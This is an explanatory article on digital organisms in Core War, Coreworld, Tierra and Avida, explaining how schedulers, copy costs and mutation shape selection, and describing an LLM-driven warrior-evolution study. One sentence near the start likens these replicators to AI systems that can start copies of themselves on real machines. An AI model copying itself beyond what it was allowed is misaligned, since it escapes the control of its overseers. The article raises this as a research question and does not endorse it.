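# Digital organisms competing for processor time in Core War, Tierra and Avida

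## What is a digital organism, and how can programs compete for processor time?

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself inside a computer world. The copies differ in ways that can be inherited, so natural selection can act on them. Researchers have bred such programs since about 1990, mainly in two systems, Tierra and Avida. Both descend from Core War, a 1984 programming game in which short programs try to wreck one another in a shared memory. Programs in all three need memory and processor time, which are limited, and in Tierra and Avida a type of program that uses its share poorly tends to die out.

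Digital organisms interested biologists because they gave them a second example of life to study. All organisms on Earth seem to belong to one family tree, so nobody can tell which of their features any living thing would have and which are accidents of life on Earth. Evolution also runs much faster inside a computer. Ofria and Wilke estimated in *Avida* that a desktop computer of the time could take 10,000 digital organisms through 20,000 generations in a day, while a similar experiment with bacteria had taken more than ten years. The runs also produced parasites, cheats and defences against parasites that nobody had written into them. AI systems that can start more copies of themselves now raise some of the same questions on real machines.

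### Memory, instructions and turns

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, and a cell's number is its address. Each cell holds a value, which can be plain data or stand for an instruction, such as "copy the contents of this cell to that one", "add one" or "jump to that address". A program is a sequence of cells holding instructions. The processor uses an instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction. It fetches that instruction, carries it out, moves the pointer to the next cell, or to another address if the instruction was a jump, and repeats. Here a processor cycle means the execution of one instruction.

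A program's instructions sit in memory like any other values, so a program can read its own instructions and write them somewhere else. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes the 80-instruction program he used to seed Tierra. It finds the addresses of its beginning and end, subtracts to get its length, and allocates a free block of memory of that size. A loop then copies one instruction per pass. When the loop finishes, a "divide" instruction gives the new block its own instruction pointer, so the copy runs as a separate program. The first copy takes 839 cycles and each later one 813, because the program measures itself only once. This works out to about ten cycles for every instruction copied.

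A single processor executes these instructions one after another, so many programs can run side by side only by taking turns. The scheduler is the rule that allocates the turns, and a time slice is the number of cycles a program receives on its turn. If the slices are short compared with the number of cycles a program needs to copy itself, the programs behave nearly as if each had its own processor, but they still share a limited supply of cycles. In the Avida experiments of *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, the average organism gets 30 cycles in each unit of time. A population of 1,000 therefore shares 30,000 cycles per unit of time, and an organism that gets more than the average leaves fewer for the others.

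Digital organisms run on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and their code does nothing outside it. Ray had three reasons for building one. First, self-copying code that evolved on real hardware might become a kind of virus that was hard to remove because it kept changing, whereas a Tierran program is only data to the real computer. Second, a simulated machine can still be used after the hardware underneath it is replaced. Third, and most important for evolution, ordinary machine languages are "brittle", meaning that almost any random change to a working program breaks it, and the designer of a virtual machine can choose a language that tolerates more changes. In Avida, for instance, every sequence of instructions is a legal program. Even so, in the first paper on Avida, *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown put the share of mutations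 that produce a non-viable program above 90 per cent.

### What natural selection needs

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the usual statement of the conditions for evolution by natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect. These conditions don't require genes or cells, and self-copying programs can meet all three. Copies resemble the original, copying errors introduce differences, and some of the altered programs copy themselves faster than others.

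Selection does not require scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share of the population rises, although neither takes anything from the other. Scarcity adds displacement. Once memory is full, every new program must replace an old one, so a type whose share is falling also shrinks in number.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that common versions of these conditions overlook how quickly types reproduce, which matters directly for programs. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), he imagined two types that both split into two offspring, one after a day and the other after two days. Both types have the same number of offspring per parent, but the quick type multiplies by 2 each day and the slow one by the square root of 2, about 1.41, so the quick type takes over. Fitness therefore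 has to be a rate, which here is the rate at which a type leaves copies that can themselves reproduce.

Selection need not end with one winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* discusses cases in which each of two types does better when it is rare, so the population settles at a mixture of both. In ecological terms, a program that reproduces by using another program's code or processor time is a parasite, and the program it uses is its host. A niche is the set of resources and conditions that a type depends on. Competitive exclusion is the rule that types cannot go on sharing a single niche, because the one that uses it best crowds out the rest. Adami, one of Avida's makers, describes this rule in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* as a limit on numbers, with no more species able to coexist than there are resources to live on. He also mentions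 the best-known apparent exception, ocean plankton, where many species seem to live on few resources.

### The accounting

For programs, the rate of reproduction breaks down into quantities that an experimenter can read off the machine:

**copies per unit time = (cycles received ÷ copy cost) × share of copies that can reproduce − deaths**

All terms are per organism. A type can gain by getting more cycles, needing fewer per copy, spoiling fewer copies, or living longer. Ofria, Adami and Collier use nearly the same expression for Avida in *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*. They divide an organism's share of the resource by its replication time, then multiply by the probability that a copy is exact or altered in a way that makes no difference. Because of these harmlessly altered copies, the share of copies that can reproduce is usually larger than the copy fidelity, the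 share that are exact.

Take two types that receive equal cycles and die at the same rate. One needs 800 cycles per copy, close to the cost of Ray's first program, and the other needs 400. Every copy works and starts copying at once, so each type doubles whenever its members have each had enough cycles for one copy. Leaving deaths aside, one program of each type grows like this:

| Cycles each organism has had | Programs of the 800-cycle type | Programs of the 400-cycle type | Fast programs per slow one |
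|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 800 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 8,000 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

After 8,000 cycles the slow type has doubled 10 times and the fast type 20 times, so the ratio of fast to slow has grown about a thousandfold. Deaths at an equal rate keep the totals down but don't change this ratio, because they cut both columns by the same factor. If a world has room for 1,000 programs and starts with 999 slow ones and one fast one, the fast type makes up about half the population once every program has had 8,000 cycles. After another 8,000, roughly one slow program is left. This process is called competitive exclusion, and a shorter copying time is enough to cause it.

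The fast type can die out by chance while it consists of a single program. Ofria and Wilke note that when each newborn in Avida replaces a random neighbour, about half of all organisms die before producing any offspring.

The formula is also a little rough, because it ignores when copies are made. Suppose that half of the fast type's copies in the example cannot reproduce. In 8,000 cycles, a fast program makes 20 copies, of which 10 work, and a slow one makes 10 that all work, so the formula gives the two types the same score. But the fast type's working copies start copying sooner, so 100 working fast programs become 150 after 400 cycles and 225 after 800, by which time 100 slow ones have become 200. Over the full 8,000 cycles, the fast type gains about threefold on the slow type, ignoring the space its failed copies take up. The formula shows which quantities matter and in which direction,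 but predicting a close race also requires following the timing.

### From Core War to Avida

Core War's players found that programs that copied themselves did well, because a copy could keep running after the original was hit. The copies were identical, so the game had reproduction without variation. At Los Alamos, Steen Rasmussen built a similar world, except that its copy instruction sometimes wrote a random instruction instead of the right one. These errors supplied the variation that evolution needs, but the programs copied themselves over one another until none could reproduce.

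Accounts of this experiment differ. Ofria and Wilke say that Rasmussen began it in 1990 with a self-copying ancestor. Adami gives 1989, which fits *How I created life in a virtual universe*, where Ray (1993) recalls that Rasmussen was already at work when Ray visited in October 1989. Ray also recalls that Rasmussen hoped self-copying would arise by itself from a soup of instructions. The subtitle of *Core-Evolution*, by Rasmussen, Feldberg, Hindsholm and colleagues, includes the phrase "emergence of cooperative structures", which also suggests this aim. Rasmussen may well have tried both approaches.

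Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist who had spent years in the rain forests of Costa Rica, put a working self-copier into Tierra from the start and gave each program a block of memory that others could read but not overwrite. Tierra first ran on 3 January 1990, and Ray published it in 1991. Chris Adami used Tierra for research from 1992. In the summer of 1993 he, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began writing Avida, which gave them finer control over experiments and better measurements.

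Core War, Tierra and Avida allocate processor time and space differently. In Core War, the two sides take turns executing one instruction each, and memory is open to attack. Tierra gives its programs time slices from a queue and kills programs when memory runs short. Avida has a fixed number of places for organisms and divides processor cycles among them in proportion to a number called merit, which an organism can raise by performing certain computations.

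### Synthesis, simulation and preset scores

Tierra's programs copy themselves, use up processor time, and have descendants that differ from them. Ray (1991) stated his aim as "to synthesize rather than simulate life", meaning that the programs do not represent other organisms the way symbols in a model of a fish stock represent fish. Two years later he called them "independent instances of life".

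Adami defends the distinction with an example from physics. One can study a wave on a computer by solving its equations, which creates no wave in the machine. One can also program neighbouring memory cells to act on each other like springs, disturb one of them, and watch the disturbance travel. Adami holds that this second wave is real, though a sceptic could answer that the spring rule is just another equation, solved cell by cell. Copying is a better example, because a program that writes its own code into free memory really has produced a second program, whereas a weather model produces no rain. Adami compares the arrangement to bacteria in a dish, where only the surroundings are artificial.

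Ray counts a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, though he conceded that general agreement on any such definition was unlikely. The experiments don't depend on whether digital organisms are alive. They need only the narrower claim, made in *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015), that Avida's populations have heredity, variation and differences in fitness, and so undergo Darwinian evolution. Ofria and Wilke explain that a conventional simulation of evolving genes usually contains the same assumptions as the theory it is meant to check, so it can reveal mistakes in the calculations but hardly any in the assumptions. Digital organisms can do things the theory left out, so they can also reveal mistakes in its assumptions.

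Programs can compete for processor time because nobody scores them. Engineers have long used genetic algorithms, which borrow from evolution to solve problems. A genetic algorithm generates random candidate solutions, scores each for quality, keeps mostly the better ones, varies them by random changes or by recombining their parts, and repeats until something is good enough. An outside program copies the candidates, and a scoring rule written by its author determines how many copies each one gets. A candidate cannot use its neighbour's copying code because it takes no part in the copying.

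Tierra does not score its programs. A program succeeds if it gets copies of itself made, by whatever route, and Ray expected such programs to find ways of exploiting one another "that we would never think of". For the same reason, the experimenter cannot simply look up a program's fitness. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) compares Avida organisms to bacteria. Microbiologists cannot read a bacterium's fitness from its genome, so they let strains compete and count the results. Likewise, an Avida organism has to run before anyone knows how fast it reproduces.

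Avida's organisms must copy themselves, but the experimenter also decides which computations earn extra cycles. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes this as a combination of an intrinsic criterion and one imposed from outside. The reward still differs from a genetic algorithm's score because it is processor time, which the organism must use to produce offspring. Code for adding two numbers takes cycles to run and to copy, and if it uses more cycles than the reward provides, the programs that can add will lose to those that cannot.

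## How do programs fight in Core War, and do they evolve?

Core War is the oldest of the three worlds, and people write the programs that compete in it. A. K. Dewdney, a computer scientist at the University of Western Ontario, introduced the game in *Scientific American* in May 1984, after building a first version with a student, David Jones. Each player writes a program, called a warrior, in a small machine language named Redcode. A simulator places the warriors in a shared memory, the core, and runs them against one another. Players cannot intervene once the battle begins.

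### The core and its rules

The rules have changed several times. *Annotated Draft of the Proposed 1994 Core War Standard* (Durham and Strack, 1994) sets out the version that most players still use. On the usual settings, the core has 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. It is circular, so the cell after the last one is the first. A warrior may have up to 100 instructions, and the simulator loads the warriors at random positions at least 100 cells apart. Addresses in Redcode are distances from the instruction that uses them ("three cells ahead", "two cells back"), so a warrior cannot find out where in the core it is, and it has to search to find its opponent.

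In each turn, the simulator executes one instruction from each warrior. The 1994 draft has 14 operations, and most of them copy a cell, do arithmetic, compare two cells or jump to another address. SPL ("split") starts a new process, a stream of execution with its own instruction pointer. DAT only stores data, and a process that reaches a DAT ends. A warrior begins with one process and loses when it has none left. If two warriors are still running after 80,000 turns, the battle is a tie.

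Any warrior can write to any cell, including those that hold its opponent's code. The usual attack is therefore to copy a DAT, which players call a bomb, into a cell that the enemy will later execute. The bomb kills a process only when that process executes it.

### The Imp and the Dwarf

The smallest warrior, the Imp, is a single instruction:

**MOV 0, 1**

MOV copies one cell to another. Here the source is at distance 0, the MOV itself, and the destination is at distance 1, the next cell. The instruction pointer then moves on one cell, as it does after any ordinary instruction, and lands on the copy the Imp just made. The Imp travels through the core at one cell per turn, leaving a trail of copies, and takes 8,000 turns to go all the way round.

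An Imp is hard to stop but seldom wins. When it runs through another warrior, it replaces the code there with MOV 0, 1, which is a valid instruction. The other warrior's process eventually lands in the trail and becomes a second Imp. That process still counts for its original side, so both sides keep running until time is up.

The Dwarf, another of Dewdney's warriors, does leave something deadly behind. *The beginners' guide to Redcode* gives it in this form:

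| Cell | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ADD #4, 3 | Adds 4 to the number stored in cell 3 |
| 1 | MOV 2, @2 | Copies cell 3 to the address that the number in cell 3 points to |
| 2 | JMP -2 | Jumps back to cell 0 |
| 3 | DAT #0, #0 | Serves as the bomb, and also stores the distance to the target |

On the first pass through the loop, the number in cell 3 becomes 4, and the Dwarf copies cell 3 four cells further on, to cell 7. The next passes bomb cells 11, 15, 19 and so on. Each bomb takes three instructions. The Dwarf bombs every fourth cell of the 8,000 in the core, so a full sweep takes 2,000 bombs and 6,000 turns. The last bomb lands on cell 3 itself, which does no harm because the Dwarf is copying the cell onto itself. The Dwarf avoids damaging its own code only because 8,000 is divisible by 4. In a core of 8,001 cells, it would soon bomb its own code.

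A warrior that stays put and occupies four or more cells in a row cannot escape a Dwarf, and is first hit after about 3,000 turns on average. A warrior of three instructions can sit safely between the bombs, because later sweeps hit the same cells as the first.

The result of a battle between an Imp and a Dwarf can be calculated exactly. The Imp moves three cells in the time the Dwarf's line of bombs moves four, so the bombs gain one cell on the Imp each time one falls. Because they gain only one cell at a time, they cannot jump over it. If they catch up, a bomb lands on the cell the Imp is about to execute, and the Imp dies. When the Imp starts 500 cells ahead, this happens about 2,000 cells from the Dwarf, and in general the distance is four times the head start. An Imp that starts more than about 2,000 cells ahead gets round the circle and into the Dwarf's code first, and the battle ends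 in a tie. The Dwarf therefore wins from about a quarter of the possible starting positions and ties from the rest. Dewdney's original Dwarf bombed every fifth cell, so its bombs gained two cells at a time and would have stepped over the Imp half the time.

### Why more processes bring no more processor time

In the 1984 game each side had one process. The following year, in *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*, Dewdney added the SPL instruction after many readers had asked for something like it. He then had to decide how the simulator should divide its time when one side had more processes than the other.

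Dewdney chose to alternate between the two sides, so that each gets half the processor and its processes take turns within that half. If side A has three processes and side B has two, they run in the order A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B1 and so on. He could instead have run all of A's processes, then all of B's, which would give A three instructions for every two of B's. Under that scheme, a side with 1,000 processes would leave a single-process opponent almost no time, and Dewdney thought this would reward unlimited multiplication and leave little room for clever play. In the 1994 rules, each warrior has a queue of up to 8,000 processes, and the simulator takes the next one from the queue each turn.

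Splitting into more processes slows each one down, so a thousand Imps each move a thousand times slower than one. In Dewdney's example, the Imp Gun, a three-instruction loop, launches one Imp after another at the Imp Pit, a two-instruction loop that writes a zero into the cell just in front of itself every other turn. A single Imp stays in that cell for only one turn, so it gets past half the time. With two Imps running, each moves only every second turn, so an arriving Imp stays in the cell for two turns and the zero lands on it. This stops the Imp unless the second one is close enough behind to repair the damage.

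Splitting makes a program more robust, because the enemy must kill every process to win. It can't produce growth of the kind in the earlier table of fast and slow copiers. If one side of a Core War battle has a copier that needs 800 cycles per copy and the other has one that needs 400, then, ignoring damage, the slow side has 8 copies after 8,000 turns and the fast side has 16. The fast side's lead never exceeds two to one, however long the battle runs. When every copy had its own cycles, the same two programs reached 1,024 and 1,048,576 copies. A type of program can take over a world by copying faster only if the scheduler gives each copy its own time, as the schedulers of Tierra and Avida do.

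### Copiers, bombers and scanners

Copying nevertheless won the first Core War tournament, held at the Computer Museum in Boston in 1986. Dewdney reported in *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* that 31 programs took part. The winner, MICE by Chip Wendell, had only eight instructions. Two formed a loop that copied the program 833 cells further on, an SPL started the copy running, and then the original began again. Each copy also checked whether its first cell still held a zero. If something had overwritten that cell, the copy jumped to a DAT and ended itself, so that an Imp could not capture its process.

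In the final round MICE met CHANG1, a warrior that combined bombing with a small Imp factory. Bombs killed some of the copies, and others shut themselves down when the Imps arrived. But MICE kept producing new ones, and in one battle a copy landed on CHANG1's main program and destroyed it. By then CHANG1 had enough Imps running to survive until time ran out. All four battles were ties, and MICE won the title by beating another of Wendell's programs, MIDGET.

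Players later sorted warriors into three main types, named after the game rock, paper, scissors. Bombers like the Dwarf are stones, copiers like MICE are paper, and scanners, which search the core for the enemy before attacking, are scissors.

Paper tends to beat stone because a copier spreads through the core faster than a bomber can destroy all the copies, as *My First Corewar Book* explains. Stone tends to beat scissors because a scanner needs more code, which makes it easier to hit, and because the stone's bombs look like targets to the scanner.

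Scissors beat paper by exploiting the rule about processor time. A copier is easy to find because it is everywhere, and *Replicator Warriors* describes it as an easy target for a "stun" attack. A scanner can stun by writing SPL 0, an instruction that starts a new process at its own address. A process that reaches this cell keeps splitting, and the victim's queue fills with processes that do nothing useful. With 8,000 processes in the queue, each one runs once every 8,000 turns. A copy that takes 18 instructions to make would then take 144,000 turns, longer than the battle. This gives the scanner time to clear the core with DATs.

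*Core War*, an introduction for new players, says only that each type "usually" or "normally" beats the next, and many good warriors combine two types. Still, because the types beat each other in a circle, no warrior is simply the best, and how well one does depends on which others have entered.

### Why copying in Core War is not evolution

The program MICE reproduces, and a version that copied itself faster would presumably do better. But Redcode's MOV instruction makes exact copies, so the game has no inherited variation for selection to act on.

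Enemy bombs do alter some copies, and a damaged copy that still works could pass its damage on. But nearly all such changes break the program, and the battle ends after 80,000 turns, enough for about 4,400 copies of MICE at most. The next battle starts from the author's original code. Warriors did improve from year to year, because players studied the winners and wrote better ones. That process has variation, inheritance and selection of a sort, but it takes place among the players.

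Frederick Stahl had tried adding mutation to self-copying programs long before Core War, as he described in a letter that Dewdney printed in 1985. Inspired by a 1959 article on self-reproducing machines, he programmed creatures on an IBM 650, a 1950s computer. They crawled through a closed strip of memory, ate every cell that was not zero, and copied themselves once they had eaten enough. The copying occasionally introduced random changes. He gave up after a run in which a sterile mutant ate the only fertile creature. Computers of the time had room for only one or two creatures, too few for the population to survive a bad mutation.

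### Coreworld

Rasmussen and colleagues began working with Core War at Los Alamos in 1989. Their world became known as Coreworld, and they named its simulator VENUS in response to MARS, the Core War simulator. The core had 3,584 cells and used the ten Redcode instructions that existed then. Programs were not divided into opposing sides, and all processes shared a single queue with 220 places. The simulator ran every process in the queue during each update of the core, so a new copy of a program got its own processor time until the queue was full.

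Besides making MOV prone to copying errors, they started new processes at random places from time to time, so that the core could not go completely dead. They gave each cell a small supply of computing resources, which was used up by running instructions and then gradually refilled. They called a core with a quick refill a jungle and one with a slow refill a desert. They also limited each instruction to reading and writing within a set distance of itself.

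Some runs started from random instructions, and others from a random core containing one self-copier, MICE. So the two accounts of the experiment, one with a self-copying ancestor and one without, are each right about some of the runs.

No program designed by a person lasted, including MICE. Adami blames the overwriting described earlier. By a rough estimate, each copy of MICE is damaged about every 21 updates, hardly longer than the 18 it needs to reproduce. Starting from one program, eight doublings, or 144 updates, are enough to fill all 220 places in the queue. If all 220 processes are running intact copies, they make about 12 new copies per update. A new copy landing at random damages an existing one if it starts one to seven cells before or after the existing copy's start, which is 14 of 3,584 positions. Copying errors do further damage.

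Rasmussen and colleagues put more weight on the brittleness of Redcode programs in a constantly noisy core. The two explanations are compatible, since overwriting does so much harm only because the programs cannot tolerate it. In Tierra, Ray addressed the overwriting by letting each program write only to its own memory.

Once the copiers had gone, some broken copies of MICE still contained a working loop. The loop now copied a single instruction over and over, filling large parts of the core with it. In one run, 2,859 of the 3,584 cells held the comparison instruction CMP after 110,000 updates. In another, 1,323 cells held ADD, and only 78 of the 220 possible processes were still running.

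In a few runs, a mixture of MOV and SPL instructions spread through the core and kept itself going. The MOVs copied MOVs and SPLs into nearby cells, and the SPLs supplied the processes that executed them. In one case the core held more than 800 copies of each instruction, which together filled well over a third of it. Random errors did little harm because the instructions were in no particular order. The researchers called these mixtures cooperative structures and presented them as their main result.

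Adami called the experiments unsuccessful as experiments in evolution, and the paper's results give reason to agree. Rasmussen and colleagues found that the process got stuck after three transitions, and they did not claim open-ended evolution. The mixture grew more like a chemical reaction than an organism. It never made a true copy of itself, and it had no distinct individuals that could pass their differences to offspring. The experiments are better evidence that a self-maintaining pattern can arise from noisy code than that natural selection was at work.

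### Breeding warriors from outside

In another approach, warriors fight in the core but reproduce outside it. An experimenter runs a genetic algorithm on a population of warriors and scores them by their results in battle.

*evolving warriors* describes an early attempt, from about 1990, to breed warriors by exchanging instructions between two parents and occasionally flipping bits. Having all 1,000 warriors in a generation fight one another would have taken 999,000 battles, so the experimenter planned to test them in smaller groups and then match the best against each other. Even that test was still running the next morning, so the experimenter cut the first experiment to two generations of 80 warriors and recorded the results of paired battles by hand. The two best warriors entered that year's international tournament and finished second and third from last, though one of them beat a finalist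 in a battle.

A second experiment tested 1,000 warriors per generation against a few known opponents, including past champions. Each generation took about a day. After three generations, distinct types had appeared. "Hiders" had shrunk to a single instruction that jumped to itself, which made them very hard to hit and earned them many ties. "Blind-bombers" fired at one cell after another and eventually bombed themselves if the enemy got out of the way. The scoring rule helps to explain the hiders, since each tie was worth one point and a warrior could collect many points just by staying alive.

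Later researchers bred more successful warriors, including some of the best in the "nano" version of the game, which uses a much smaller core. But Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) report in *Digital Red Queen* that most of these methods did not carry over to a full-size core. The team then tried a new source of variation.

### Digital Red Queen

Kumar and colleagues, at MIT and the company Sakana AI, used a large language model, an AI system that writes text and code, to mutate warriors. They gave the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a short manual of Redcode and an existing warrior, and told it to change the program in ways that might make it fight better. Random changes to Redcode mostly produce junk, as they did in Rasmussen's programs, but a model trained on a great deal of code can propose changes that at least have a chance of working.

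The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that organisms must keep adapting to keep their place because their rivals and parasites adapt too. The hypothesis is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place.

A run begins with one warrior. In the first round, the program searches for a warrior that beats it. In the second, it searches for one that does well against both of these, and so on, with each round's champion joining the list of opponents. Earlier champions never change. Within a round, the search repeats four steps:

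1. It picks a warrior at random from an archive.
2. The language model rewrites that warrior.
3. The new version fights in the core against the earlier champions, and the program averages the results of 20 battles from different starting positions.
4. The new version enters the archive if it beats the score of the warrior that holds its place there.

The archive is a grid that sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much of the core they use. Each warrior competes for a place only with others in the same square, so an unusual design can survive long enough to be improved. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single square, the search did significantly worse.

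At every moment of a battle, the surviving warriors divide a fixed number of points, so a warrior scores more by staying alive while others die. In a battle between two, each gets 1 point if both survive to the end. A warrior that kills its opponent halfway through gets 1.5, and the opponent gets 0.5.

The first experiment used only one round. For each of 294 warriors written by people, the researchers ran a separate search for a program that would beat it.

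| Warriors tested | Human-written warriors they beat |
|---|---|
| One warrior from the model, with no search | 1.7% on average |
| The best of eight attempts, results pooled | 22.1% |
| All the evolved warriors, results pooled | 89.1%, or 96.3% counting ties |
| A single evolved warrior | 27.9% on average, counting ties |

The last two rows differ so much because each evolved warrior was a specialist. The search could find a warrior that did well against almost any single opponent, but that warrior usually failed against the others.

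In the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human-written warriors, continued each for many rounds, and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors not used in the search. On average, later champions beat or tied more of these than earlier ones did. One of the better warriors beat 80 per cent of them. The most successful designs tended to start many processes and use little of the core, as expected from the turn rule, since an opponent has to stop every process.

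Using older champions as opponents also weakened the stone-paper-scissors pattern, in which one champion beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. The number of these three-way cycles fell by 77 per cent when each round used the ten previous champions as opponents instead of only the latest. When programs have to beat only the latest champion, a run can drop a defence and then need it again.

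The researchers were most surprised that separate runs converged in behaviour. They described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against each of the 317 human-written opponents. The runs had started from different warriors, but over the rounds these scores became more alike across runs, while the source code did not become more alike. The researchers compare this with separate lineages in nature that evolved wings or eyes by different genetic routes.

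The effect is weak, appearing only as a statistical trend across many runs, and the fitted curves imply that full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. Some of the effect may come from the measure itself, because if most late champions beat most opponents, their lists of scores must look fairly similar, whatever tactics they use. All the runs also shared one language model, one scoring rule and one set of test opponents, so they were less independent than separate lineages in nature. The change within each run slows down partly because one more opponent matters less when there are already nine.

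The most important limit on this work as an example of evolution is that the researchers do the selecting. They wrote the scoring rule and the grid, and they decided that old champions should stay fixed, whereas real rivals would adapt in return. *Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's own summary, proposes a version in which many warriors evolve side by side and adapt to each other. That would be closer to a living community, but a score could still decide which warriors have descendants. In the present version, a warrior that fills the core with its own copies keeps only the points they helped it win after the battle ends. The archive stores one text of the program, and the language model writes the next generation.

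## How does Tierra share out processor time, and what does that select for?

Tierra gives every program its own turns on the processor, so copying quickly gives a program an advantage that it could not in Core War. Ray could make the length of a turn depend on the length of the program. This setting largely determined whether the programs in a run shrank, grew, or stayed the same size for hundreds of millions of cycles and then changed size abruptly.

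### The soup and its language

Ray called Tierra's memory the soup, and in most of his early runs it held about 60,000 instructions. Each organism in it has a simulated processor with an instruction pointer, four registers (slots for the numbers it is using), a small stack for putting numbers aside, and a flag that records errors.

Tierra's language has 32 instructions, so each fits in five bits (ones and zeros). The version of Redcode that Ray knew had only ten operations, but its instructions also contain numbers, such as the distances in MOV 0, 1. Ray estimated that counting these gives about 100 billion different instructions, and he suspected that such a large range made a language brittle. In Tierra, a random change to an instruction always produces another of the 32, all of which are valid. Ray based the size of the instruction set on the genetic code, in which 64 "words" of DNA stand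 for 20 amino acids.

The instructions contain no numbers, so an organism has to build any number it needs. The program Ray wrote makes a 4 by setting a register to zero, flipping its lowest bit to get 1, and doubling that twice.

Jumps cannot specify an address either. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing and serve as markers, written here as 0 and 1. A jump followed by the markers 0 0 0 1 sends the instruction pointer to the nearest place where the opposite pattern, 1 1 1 0, occurs. The search goes outwards in both directions, usually for no more than 200 to 400 instructions in the early runs. If it finds nothing, the jump has no effect and the processor records an error. Ray borrowed the idea from proteins, which bind to one another by matching shapes. An organism can therefore work wherever it lies in the soup, but its jumps can also land in a neighbour's code.

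To prevent the overwriting that ruined Coreworld's programs, Tierra lets an organism write only to its own block of memory and to one other block that it has reserved for a copy. Organisms can still read and execute instructions anywhere in memory, and parasites later copied themselves by executing other organisms' code.

### One copy, cycle by cycle

Ray wrote a single organism, the ancestor, by hand to test the simulator while he debugged it. It only copies itself. Its 80 instructions include 48 markers, in groups of four.

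The ancestor begins with the marker 1 1 1 1 and ends with the marker 1 1 1 0, followed by one spare instruction that separates it from its neighbour. It searches backwards for the first marker and forwards for the second, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory, copies its code there and divides. The parent can no longer write to the copy, and then reserves another block.

Following the instruction pointer through Ray's listing of the program accounts for all 839 cycles of the first copy:

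| Step | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Find both ends and work out the length | 27 |
| Reserve memory and enter the copying routine | 9 |
| Copy 80 instructions | 794 |
| Leave the routine and divide | 9 |
| **Total** | **839** |

For later copies the parent skips the 27 cycles of measuring and spends one on jumping back, which gives 813.

The ancestor spends nearly all its time in the copying loop, which takes ten cycles per instruction copied. Four of the ten copy the instruction, reduce the count of instructions still to copy, and move the "from" and "to" addresses on by one each. One tests whether the count has reached zero, and another jumps back to the top. The remaining four step over a group of markers in the middle of the loop and achieve nothing, so the ancestor left plenty of room for improvement.

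### The queues for turns and for death

Tierra's scheduler, which Ray called the slicer, gives each organism in a circular queue a time slice in turn. A newborn joins the queue just ahead of its parent, so it waits almost a full round for its first slice.

A soup that starts with one ancestor fills after about 400,000 instructions. It then holds about 375 organisms, each building a copy of itself. Ray's laptop executed 12 million Tierran instructions an hour, so filling the soup took about two minutes.

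Then the killing starts. Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that without a mechanism for death the creatures would live for ever and leave no room for births. He called this mechanism the reaper. Whenever memory fills beyond a set level, such as 80 per cent, it kills the organism at the top of a second queue until enough memory is free. (The 80 per cent cannot have held strictly in the runs with 375 organisms, because that many, with a copy each, need all 60,000 cells.)

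Newborns join this queue at the bottom. An organism moves up one place each time it causes an error, unless the one above it has caused more. It moves down one place when it successfully executes either of two error-prone instructions, unless it has caused more errors than the one below it. Faulty programs therefore die early, and sound ones live longer but not indefinitely. The reaper frees a dead organism's memory without erasing the code, which stays there until something writes over it.

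*Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (Ray, 1998) prints the log of a sample run, which we can use to estimate how much processor time an organism gets in its lifetime. In each of the second, third and fourth million cycles, there were between 850 and 1,010 births and almost exactly as many deaths. Dividing a million cycles by the number of deaths gives an average of roughly 1,000 to 1,200 cycles per organism. That is enough for the first copy, which takes 839 cycles, but not for a second, which would be ready after 1,652. This agrees with Ray's observation that organisms at this stage generally reproduce only once before they die.

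A program with a lower copy cost can fit in more copies before the reaper reaches it. For such programs to appear, the copies have to vary, and Tierra introduces changes in three ways:

- **Copying errors.** The simulator flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that organisms copy. Roughly one in 12 to one in 31 of the ancestor's copies therefore contains an error.
- **Background mutation.** About once every 10,000 cycles, the simulator flips a bit somewhere in the soup, whether or not an organism occupies the spot. An organism that escaped the reaper would eventually die of this.
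- **Flawed execution.** Now and then an instruction gives a slightly wrong result. Adding one, for instance, may add two or nothing.

None of these directly changes a program's length, but a flipped bit can turn one marker into the other or into a different instruction. An organism that finds the wrong end marker measures itself wrongly, and its offspring can be much shorter or longer than the parent.

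### Which length the slicer favours

In Ray's earliest experiments every organism received an equal slice, according to Standish, in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*. Ray then made the slice adjustable:

**slice = constant × length^power**

The experimenter chooses the power. Suppose that all organisms use the same number of cycles per instruction copied, so that the copy cost is proportional to length. Then:

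**copies per round of the queue = slice ÷ copy cost, which is proportional to length^(power − 1)**

Tierra can give each program a time slice proportional to its length raised to a chosen power. With a power of 0, all slices are equal, so a program twice as long reproduces half as often. Powers below 1 let short programs copy themselves faster, and powers above 1 favor long ones. With a power of 1, length doesn't affect how fast a program reproduces, and Ray called this setting size-neutral.

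The smallest self-copying organism that Ray reports has 22 instructions and makes its first copy in 146 cycles. Compared with the ancestor, it does this well:

| Power | Its slice, as a share of the ancestor's | Copies it makes for each one by the ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal slices) | 100% | 5.75 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 3.0 |
| 1 (proportional to length) | 27.5% | 1.6 |
| 1.35 | 17% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.4 |

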